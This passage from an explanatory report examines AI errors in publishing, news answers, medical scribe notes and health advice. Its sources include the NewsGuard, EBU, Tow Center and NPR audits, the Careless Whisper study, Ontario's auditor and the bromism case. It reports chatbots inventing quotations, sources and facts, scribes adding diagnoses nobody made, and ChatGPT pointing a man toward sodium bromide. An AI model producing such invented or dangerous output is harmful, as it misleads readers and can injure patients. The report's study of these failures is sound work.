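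The technology journalist Kara Swisher told the paper that she "never said" the quotation attributed to her. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two passages attributed to her book weren't in it, and that she disagreed with them. The academic Meredith Broussard did make the remark attributed to her, but in a radio interview, not in the book that Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised only the first half of his quotation. Courts also see both fabricated and misrepresented sources.

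Rosenbaum had disclosed in his acknowledgements that he used ChatGPT and Claude, which gave readers some warning but didn't show them which quotations to doubt. He took responsibility and promised to correct the text. He also maintained that the errors did not diminish the larger questions the book raises. That is true, but they may undermine some of its answers, because the book used Barrett's supposed words to explain how teenagers decide what is true, and Barrett thinks the explanation is wrong. Wired, which had published an excerpt, interviewed him again for *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain* (Knibbs, 2026) and wrote in the headline that the conversation "didn't go well".

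### Are newsroom fabrications becoming more common?

Tobitt's list has two entries from 2023, none from 2024, ten from 2025 and 21 from 2026 through mid-October. The steep rise may partly reflect how she compiled the list, since she seems to have added the oldest entries in hindsight and aims to record only the main cases. The entries also cover very different kinds of misconduct. About 12 of the 21 from 2026 involve an invented person, quotation or picture, and most of the others concern undisclosed AI writing or chatbot remarks that somebody forgot to delete.

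The invented quotations are the best evidence that fabrication in newsrooms has grown. The list has none from the early years and four from within three months of 2026. Better detection can't easily explain the difference, because people had as much reason to complain about invented quotes attributed to them in 2023 as in 2026. Newsroom fabrication therefore most likely grew, though the evidence is much weaker than it is for the courts. The numbers are tiny compared with the volume of news published every day, and nobody has checked a random sample of articles.

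Some publishers have no newsroom to catch such errors. NewsGuard, the news-rating company, also counts websites that pass off AI-generated articles as ordinary news. It had identified 49 in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. Part of that increase must come from NewsGuard searching harder, and the count doesn't measure how many people read the sites.

Brown Brothers Media had a more established audience because it bought existing titles such as Space Daily. Futurism reported in September 2026 that the company had filled them with AI-generated articles under invented bylines. One article began with the chatbot's statement that it now had all the verified sources it needed. Justin Brown, who runs the company, admitted that the bylines and some credentials were false, and said it had stopped using them in May.

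### Asking a machine for the news

The warning about audiences predates ChatGPT. In 2021, researchers at Google proposed that a search engine could use a language model to answer questions directly instead of returning a list of links. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender replied in *Situating Search* (2022) that this would take away much of what people do when they search.

Readers given a list of links can see who published each page, compare the accounts, and notice that their question was badly put. They lose most of that when they get one fluent paragraph instead, and have little to go on if it is false. Shah and Bender worried about verification and information literacy, the skill of judging sources, which people maintain through practice. Part of their objection would therefore stand even if the answers were always right. Audits can test only the other part, by measuring how often the answers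 are wrong or badly sourced.

### The broadcasters' audits

The BBC published the first large test in February 2025. Its journalists put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant issues in 51% of the answers.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC to find out whether the problem went beyond English. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers the same four assistants, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries tested them in 14 languages. They used 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*, and graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025. Their journalists judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, added a slant, and gave enough context for someone new to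 the subject.

They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31% of all answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as hallucinated details or outdated information.

Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* carried the line "AI news wrong half the time", which the figures don't support. If 45% of answers had a significant issue and 20% had a major accuracy problem, then more than half of the flawed answers had some other problem, usually with sourcing. A wrong source matters to a reader who wants to check the answer, which was Shah and Bender's point, but the answer can still be true.

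Gemini also raised the average. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

A Polish body that measures newspaper readership repeated the exercise and presented its results in January 2026. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) describes them as close to those from other countries. The EBU seems not to have run another round. It was still quoting the 45% figure at a United Nations side event in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), when the answers behind the figure were about a year old.

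### Finding the original article

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the sources of 200 extracts from news articles. Its researchers asked each tool to name the article, publisher and date and to supply a link. They had chosen extracts that an ordinary Google search could easily trace to the original.

ChatGPT's search tool was completely right on 28% of the 200 extracts and completely wrong on 57%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Perplexity did best of the eight tools but was still wrong 37% of the time. ChatGPT was the only tool that attempted all 200 extracts, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

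Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, ran a test closer to normal use. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, with a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) reports that they gave him 839 links, of which 311 led to an article. The article matched the chatbot's summary in only 142 cases. The rest of the summaries were at best partly accurate, or copied the article's wording.

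That is 17% of all the links. Someone who clicked on one of the other 83% would have had a chance to discover that something was wrong, unlike someone who read only the summary. Roy found fabrications in the summaries too. For example, Grok wrote that the mother of a missing toddler had abandoned the child to go on holiday, which no news outlet had reported.

### Repeating false claims

NewsGuard's series tests whether chatbots can recognise falsehoods already in circulation. For each edition, its analysts choose ten false claims from the news and put each one to the chatbots as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Each chatbot therefore gives 30 answers.

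In August 2025, the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The Decoder reports that Claude did so in three of 30 answers (10%), while Perplexity went from a perfect score in 2024 to repeating almost half of the claims.

The headline about a doubling leaves out something important. In 2024 the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts, and in 2025 they declined none, as Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* notes. Subtraction gives the share of claims that they rebutted:

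| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rebutted the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots spread more falsehoods and also corrected more of them, because they had stopped declining to answer. The share of their answers that were false rose from 26% to 35%, which is a real deterioration but far less than a doubling.

NewsGuard blames web search for part of the problem. In 2024 many chatbots relied on training data that ended months earlier, so they often said they couldn't discuss recent events. Once they could search the web, their results included sites that propagandists had set up. In the first hours of a news story, false posts can easily outnumber accurate reports. Retrieval, which legal publishers marketed as a cure for hallucination, is only as reliable as the material retrieved.

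NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate was just over 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on a new set of claims. The latest edition covers tests from May 2026, but NewsGuard gives the result only to readers who fill in a form.

A test in August 2026 was better because it compared chatbots with search engines. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had actually shelled. They put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

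On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time. NPR also counted how often each kind of tool failed to challenge the story at all. Chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, and the AI summaries that appear above search results failed most often. For this sort of question, the answer to Shah and Bender may therefore depend on which AI product a person uses in place of ordinary search results.

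In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims about wars and fake images, in some cases after it had published a correction. It also asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right and mostly avoided repeating well-known myths, but they were less reliable on facts that had changed. In mid-September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

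Another mistake shows how hard such errors can be to spot. Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316, and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the total included people who arrived on 1 August, so the answer was too high. A reader would have to redo the sum from the official figures to notice.

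### Why the figures differ

These audits are easy to quote as if they measured one thing.

| Audit | What the systems had to handle | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, February 2025 | Questions about the news | Any significant issue | 51% |
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Extracts to trace to their source | A completely wrong answer | 37% (Perplexity), 57% (ChatGPT) |
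| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims, often in leading prompts | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | Questions about the news | Any significant issue | 45% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Questions based on foreign propaganda | Not debunking the claim | About 25% |

Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that a minister has resigned but credits the story to the wrong newspaper. The broadcasters could mark that as a significant sourcing issue, and the Tow Center would mark the publisher wrong. NewsGuard would not count it as an error, because the chatbot has not repeated a false claim. Now suppose someone asks why the minister took a bribe, when there was no bribe, and the chatbot invents a motive. NewsGuard tests for this kind of error, but a set of ordinary news questions might never trigger it.

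NewsGuard's prompts are also harder than most questions people ask, because its analysts choose false claims that have already fooled someone. Its 35% is a fair measure of how chatbots handle falsehoods in circulation, but the EBU's 20% for major accuracy problems is a better guide to the error rate across all AI answers about the news.

### Have the errors become less frequent?

AI assistants have probably become slightly more accurate about news, but no series is good enough to be sure. The broadcasters saw some improvement in the BBC's results between the two rounds, though the EBU and BBC caution that the international total can't be compared directly with the first study. NewsGuard's rate went from 18% to 35% and then to just over 28%. Each round used a different set of only ten claims, so a few unusually persuasive ones could move the average by several points.

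The Next Web wrote in May 2026 that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", citing a newer study that found four chatbots still unreliable on news. That study supports the claim that chatbots are still unreliable, but only a repeat of the Tow Center's original test could support the claim that its numbers have not improved.

In September 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots, in French, for news from Russian state outlets that the European Union has sanctioned. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude supplied it, often without mentioning the sanctions. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* points out that the prompts named those outlets, so the test can't show how often chatbots supply such material unasked. OpenAI replied that it took the findings seriously and was examining them, and Anthropic said it was reviewing its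 web search for cases where users see less credible sources. As Playtech relays them, neither reply included an error rate that anyone could check later.

Most of the auditors stand to gain if chatbots do badly. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU's members are pressing regulators to act, as DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* acknowledges. The graders were journalists, who may care more about missing attribution than their readers do. NewsGuard licenses its ratings to Microsoft and can expect more such customers if chatbots fail its tests.

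The EBU published its criteria, and independent researchers found similar problems with sources, so these interests don't make the findings wrong. But NPR's test deserves extra weight because NPR, a news organisation, was reporting against its own interest when it said its new competitors had done "surprisingly well".

### What audiences believe

To find out whether these errors misled anyone, somebody has to study the readers, and surveys are the main evidence.

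More people are exposed to the errors than before. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 7% of online news consumers used AI assistants for news in 2025, and its 2026 report puts the figure for chatbots at 10%. If each user asks as many questions as before, the error rate would have to fall by 30% to keep the number of faulty answers level. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom got a higher figure by asking about any use in the past month. Its *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that 21% of adults had used an AI tool for news.

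Few of them say they trust it. In Ofcom's survey, 56% said they would trust a news story less if AI had written it. Broadcast and newspaper audiences rated their news as far more accurate than users of AI services rated theirs, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026). Two researchers at the University of Strathclyde surveyed 5,113 people in Britain, Denmark and Germany and found that 29% trusted chatbots for political information and 61% did not, as mitk.am's *Եվրոպացի ընտրողները ընտրությունների վերաբերյալ տեղեկատվություն ստանալու համար դիմում են արհեստական բանականությանը* (2026) reports.

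The Strathclyde researchers found that people who used AI for politics tended to trust the traditional media more. The researchers had expected chatbots to attract people who had given up on newspapers and television. One of the users' main reasons for turning to AI was to check facts they had come across elsewhere. This makes them more careful than critics had assumed, though a chatbot is an odd choice for checking facts.

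Yet overtrust depends on what people do, and someone who tells a pollster she distrusts chatbots may still act on whatever they tell her. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Not clicking isn't always careless, since many questions matter little and some people check in other ways. But if the other three quarters rarely look at the sources, most bad citations like those the EBU and the Tow Center found will go unnoticed.

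In a second survey, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, Reeves (2026) reports that people trust AI answers largely because of the news brands the answers cite. This makes those citations more worrying, because readers would be more likely to believe a false answer that cites the BBC, and those who never click wouldn't find out that the BBC had reported something else.

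AI has distorted news as warned, and errors remain common in every audit. The number of people misled "cannot be scored", because these surveys asked people whether they trust AI answers and didn't test whether they had come to believe anything false.

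## AI errors in medical records and health advice

Audits have shown how often chatbots get the news wrong, but not how many people believe the errors. The same evidence is missing in medicine, where it matters more because a false statement in a medical record can change a patient's treatment.

In May 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, the World Health Organization called for caution with language models in health care because their answers can look authoritative and still contain serious errors (WHO, 2023). It warned that "precipitous adoption of untested systems could lead to errors by healthcare workers" and harm patients (quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Untested AI-based tools could harm patients, WHO warns*, 2023). The agency wanted clear evidence of benefit before these tools entered routine care.

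Eight months later, WHO also warned that AI in health care could be "dangerous" for people in lower-income countries (Adam, 2024, *Medical AI could be 'dangerous' for poorer nations, WHO warns*). Most of the evidence since then comes from Britain, Canada and the United States, so it can't confirm or refute that warning.

Clinicians later made a more specific complaint about AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A BMJ article quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal raised the concern that the profession was being "swept up in the promise of ambient scribes" without thinking about the longer-term effects.

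### How a transcription program invents speech

An AI scribe usually works in two steps. A speech recognition program turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a note. Either step can add something nobody said.

The best-studied speech recognition program is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. One part converts sound into numbers, and another generates the text a piece at a time, based on both the sound and the text so far. While someone is talking, the sound mostly determines what comes next. During a pause, when there is only background noise, the program may add words that would plausibly follow the earlier text.

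In one test, a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed most of that correctly, then added a sentence about softened butter in a large mixing bowl. On a second run it added instructions for dipping sticks of something in egg wash.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper's transcripts contain invented sentences. They used 13,140 recordings, averaging about ten seconds each, from interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran each recording through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented sentences tend to change from one run to the next, so they looked for recordings whose two transcripts disagreed and ran longer than the real speech, then checked those by hand.

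Researchers found 187 recordings, or 1.4% of those tested, in which Whisper had added text that nobody spoke. Across two runs, Whisper produced 312 such transcripts, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful because they included violence, false claims about people, or a false air of authority. After one man described his wife making him a doctor's appointment, Whisper added two sentences about a handicap.

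Speakers with aphasia fared worse than other speakers (1.7% compared with 1.2%), probably largely because of pauses. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for other speakers.

None of these recordings was a medical consultation, so 1.4% isn't an error rate for hospitals. The figure is also old. When the team retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 still produced invented text. In a random sample of 250 recordings, the team found one new case.

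Even a low rate of invented sentences adds up over a long conversation. A 15-minute consultation contains 90 ten-second stretches. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing an invented sentence, about 60% of consultations would contain at least one. If the chance were 0.1%, about 9% would.

Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through programs from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the team had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its rivals, whose failures on other recordings would not have been counted.

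Whisper still has trouble with recordings that contain no speech, where the correct transcript is blank. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 87% of such clips. They cut this to 27% by adjusting the program's internal signals. An earlier study, cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), found a rate of 40% for the same version with its own set of sounds. The rate evidently depends heavily on the noise, and neither figure applies to a consultation where someone is talking most of the time.

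Hospitals were already using Whisper when most of the public learned that it hallucinated. In October 2024, the Associated Press investigation *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians had a Whisper-based scribe made by the company Nabla. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla deleted the original audio to protect patients' data, so doctors who doubted a transcript had no recording to check it against.

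The investigation is good evidence that hospitals had adopted a program with a known fault, but weaker evidence about how often the fault reached a patient's record. It also isn't fully independent of the research, because Schellmann co-wrote *Careless Whisper*.

### Twenty approved scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) includes findings on AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had approved 20 products for doctors. During the selection, it sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical evaluators judged the resulting notes.

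All 20 approved products made mistakes. Nine invented material, such as a blood test, a referral for therapy, or the finding "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out important details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests.

The products passed anyway because accuracy counted for little of the score. It was worth 20 of the 530 available points, while a company's presence in Ontario was worth 159. The pass mark was 371, and no criterion had a minimum score at this stage, so a company could have scored zero for accuracy and still qualified.

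The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had come up in testing and not "in operational use with doctors", according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. That is correct, and two consultations are too few to give an error rate. But doctors use the same products, and the test may have produced better notes than doctors get in a clinic. The companies generated their notes offline, so they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result, although they signed a statement that nobody had edited the notes.

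The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. In its guidelines, Ontario told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding a confirmation step.

### One note in three, or nearly all of them

In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues published a much larger test in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. The team wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from existing British and American recordings.

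The team also used AI models to look for errors. The models first proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then read each note and transcript and were told to reject every proposed error they reasonably could. A third model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 errors affected 177 notes, or 31.3%.

Many of the AI scribes' errors would be hard to spot without the recording. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations after telephone calls. One recorded a painkiller dose of two tablets as one tablet. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. That error could lead a hospital to withhold a standard treatment for a heart attack. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe recorded it as Gemzar,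 the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

Some of these errors might not happen in a real clinic, because a scribe with access to the patient's file would not have to fill in a missing name or date. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, the share of faulty notes fell to 24.8%.

A doctor on the team upheld 20 of a sample of 21 errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the two also accepted all 13 of the rejected errors that the team had mixed into the samples. The models may have been strict enough to reject real errors. Or clinicians may tend to agree with any error that has been flagged, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

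Fox and colleagues also tested how much the result depended on the standard. They reviewed a fifth of the notes again with the same model and a more lenient instruction. Under the strict instruction the model confirmed 9.3% of the alleged errors, and under the lenient one it confirmed 79%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained an error, depending on how demanding the reviewer was. (Fox works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, so he has an interest in showing that evaluation is difficult. The team did publish its prompts and findings for others to check.)

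This helps explain why other published figures differ so much. Fox and colleagues describe two studies by companies that make AI scribes, Palm and colleagues (2025) and Bergman and colleagues (2026). A third study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), comes from Tortus, which also sells a scribe.

| Study | What the reviewers counted | Who judged | Result |
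|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with any confirmed error | AI models told to be strict | 31.3% |
| Palm and colleagues | Notes with a hallucination | Raters answering one yes-or-no question | 31% of AI notes, 20% of doctors' notes |
| Bergman and colleagues | AI notes with an error | An automated reviewer, then clinicians without help | 24.4%, then 6.2% |
| Pimenta | Sentences with a hallucination | 50 doctors | 1.47% |

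The 1.47% in the last row is the share of sentences that contain a hallucination, which makes the product seem far better than the others. At that rate, if each note has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, about a quarter of notes contain a hallucination.

The most useful number in the table is Palm's 20% for notes that doctors wrote themselves. Doctors also forget things, mishear drug names and write down examinations they skipped, so the harm an AI scribe adds is the difference between its error rate and theirs, which is 11 percentage points on Palm's figures. In the largest comparison that Fox and colleagues found, by Reddy and colleagues, 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 people without knowing which were which. The human notes scored higher on every measure of quality, though the comparison covered only five cases.

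Omissions are also common, making up between 54% and 86% of the errors in four earlier audits. A doctor can catch a wrong drug by reading the note, but has to remember the conversation to notice that the note left something out.

### What a signature is worth

Most defences of AI scribes rely on a doctor approving the note. Neither the Ontario test nor the one by Fox and colleagues measured how many errors a doctor would catch, so the evidence on this comes mainly from individual cases.

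In 2025 a healthy man in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening after his GP practice used an AI tool called Annie to summarise a hospital letter about his visit for tonsillitis. The summary wrongly said he had type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, and listed the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". Fortune (2025) reported that a member of staff had noticed mistakes in the draft, but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

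The NHS called this a one-off human error. That may be right, and it wasn't a case of overtrust, because the employee checked the summary and found errors in it. But any system that relies on busy people to correct every draft will lose some corrections. A nurse noticed the false diagnosis at a routine blood test, before it led to any treatment.

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, collected further cases. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes an AI scribe that dropped the word "null" from a patient's test result of "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Another note told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

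Patients caught these errors after their doctors had missed them, so doctors leave at least some notes unread or barely read. The number is unknown because Healthwatch learned only about errors that patients noticed and reported, and most people never look at their notes. Some patients don't know that an AI scribe was used. In a survey for Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), 81% of respondents wanted staff to tell them about the scribe and ask permission before using it. Telling patients would also give them a reason to read the notes.

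England's rules on AI scribes are looser than they first appear. Ontario's auditor cited them as a good example because NHS England told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as low-risk medical devices. In January 2026, NHS England published a list of 19 suppliers, who certify their own compliance. By August, Stanciuc had counted 27 scribes in use and reported that the medicines regulator had not classified scribes as medical devices, so no independent test is required before a surgery buys one.

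The main benefit of AI scribes is a modest time saving. NHS England expects them to save up to two or three minutes per patient, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes*. A doctor who sees 30 patients a day could gain an hour or more, and spend some of it looking at the patient instead of the screen. Carefully comparing every note with what was said is the main safeguard against errors, but it takes up some of the time saved.

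*AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review which found that health systems track whether doctors like AI scribes but neglect patient safety. Even a randomised trial of two scribes by Lukac and colleagues fits this pattern. It covered 48,349 visits with a scribe, but the researchers learned about errors by surveying the doctors, who could only report the ones they noticed.

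### Advice without a doctor

When patients ask a chatbot for advice, no professional checks the answer for errors before they act on it. OpenAI estimates that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards*.

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranked the problem first for 2026, ahead of system outages and substandard medical products. ECRI is an American non-profit that investigates accidents and tests equipment for hospitals. When its staff tested a chatbot by asking about placing an electrode on a patient, the chatbot approved a position that could have caused burns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*.

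ECRI's experts make the ranking by weighing surveys of members, published research, laboratory tests and investigations of accidents, as Blum (2026) explains in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard*. First place means that these experts are more worried about chatbots than about anything else they considered. Because ECRI doesn't count injuries, the ranking can't show that chatbots injure more patients than anything else on the list, though journalists have sometimes cited it as if it did. The Betsy Lehman Center notes in *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI tested only general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok and left out products designed for health care.

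In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of the medical advice in Google's AI search summaries. One summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, since these patients struggle to maintain their weight and may become too weak for surgery or chemotherapy. Another summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for age or sex, so someone with serious liver disease could have concluded that they were healthy.

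Google replied that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete screenshots and that its summaries linked to reputable sources. It then removed the summaries for some of the liver searches. The Guardian had shown that dangerous answers existed, but its reporters had gone looking for them, so their findings don't show how common such answers are. Nobody who had followed one came forward.

One man followed bad advice, and his doctors wrote up the case. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. Bromide builds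 up in the body and can cause psychosis. He began to see and hear things that weren't there, and spent three weeks in hospital before he recovered.

The man who replaced chloride in his diet with bromide is the clearest published case of injury from a chatbot's health advice, apart from the deaths that families and courts have linked to chatbots. But his doctors never saw his conversation with the chatbot, so the evidence is incomplete. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it named bromide and said the answer depended on context, but gave no specific health warning. The man may have asked about chemistry or cleaning, received a similar answer, and applied it to food himself.

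### Testing trust directly

Unlike incident reports, experiments can show how people behave when an AI's advice is wrong and how they would have done without it.

Bean and colleagues ran the largest study with members of the public, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain doctor-written descriptions of medical problems. Each person had to name a possible cause and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three chatbots or to join a control group, which could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

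Given the full description, the chatbots on their own named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

Overtrust explains little of this. Users often left out important symptoms, and when a chatbot did mention the right condition, many failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The chatbots also caused some of the trouble, because small changes in wording could produce very different answers. Two people described much the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and a chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

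Critics were right that a chatbot's medical knowledge would not carry over to its users, but only partly for the reason they gave. The models tested, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. More medical knowledge alone would not help much, since the old models could already identify the answer 95% of the time. The study is mildly reassuring because most people did about as well with the chatbots as with their usual methods.

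The better evidence on overtrust itself comes from research on doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. Half received sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

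Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The faulty advice misled many doctors even though they had the medical knowledge to spot the errors and recent training that should have made them suspicious.

This is automation bias in the strict sense, but the trial was small, the cases were on paper, and the researchers planted more errors than a good model would make. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not whether doctors would do better with none. As a hypothetical example, if good advice raised a doctor's score by 5 points and bad advice lowered it by 20, the AI would help on average as long as less than a fifth of its advice was bad. Finding the real figures would take a trial with a third group that worked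 without AI.

### Why the injuries are hard to count

The evidence so far documents many errors but very few injuries to patients. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* cites the most optimistic account, from Ontario officials who had no reports of harm linked to AI scribes, which roughly 5,000 doctors in the province were using.

Most errors in an AI scribe's notes are harmless, and a dangerous one causes harm only if the doctor, the pharmacist, the nurse and the patient all miss it. AI scribes have covered millions of visits. If they often caused serious injuries, some of those injuries should have come to light through complaints, inquests or lawsuits, even without a system for tracking them.

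A lack of reported AI errors means much less in medicine than in court. Medical records are confidential, so outsiders can't search them, and a medical note has no opposing side with a reason to check it.

The harm is also hard to recognise. When a sick patient gets worse after a wrong dose, the illness may seem to be the cause. If the company has deleted the recording, no one can prove what the doctor said.

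Health authorities built their reporting systems around devices. If an infusion pump fails, the hospital knows which machine it was and where to send the report. ECRI's *AI Resources* include a guide to reporting problems with AI-enabled devices, which even covers how to tell whether a device uses AI. General chatbots are not medical devices, and American regulators have chosen not to treat AI scribes as devices either, according to Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*. A nurse who finds a false diagnosis in a note can correct it in a minute, and may reasonably not think of it as an accident to report.

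Malpractice suits may eventually fill part of the gap in documented incidents, because a lawyer for an injured patient has a reason to go through the record line by line and ask who wrote it. But such cases take years, and most doctors who use AI scribes started only recently.

The two readings are more compatible than they sound. If one health question in a million led to a hospital stay, almost any doctor would call that rare, and no experiment of a practical size would detect it. But with 40 million people asking ChatGPT health questions every day, that rate would mean about 14,600 hospital stays a year. The one-in-a-million rate is an assumption, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

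Errors in AI-written medical notes are well documented, and doctors have signed some of these notes without reading them, as warned. The amount of harm to patients "cannot be scored" for either AI scribes or chatbots.

A hospital could largely settle how often AI scribes' errors harm patients by recording a random sample of visits with the patients' consent, comparing the recordings with the notes the doctors signed, and following the patients for a few months. A second group, whose doctors wrote their own notes, would show how many of the errors would have happened anyway. As a rule of thumb, researchers who follow *n* visits and find no harm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, so 30,000 visits without an injury would put it below one in 10,000. The trial by Lukac and colleagues was big enough for that, but it didn't check the notes against the conversations.

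Harm from chatbot advice is harder to track because people use chatbots at home. Emergency departments and poison centres could ask every patient whether they had consulted a chatbot, what it told them, and whether the conversation was still on their phone. That would turn up more cases like the bromide poisoning. To learn whether chatbots do more harm than good, researchers would also need to find people who went to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to, and no reporting system collects those cases.

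## Deaths linked to chatbots

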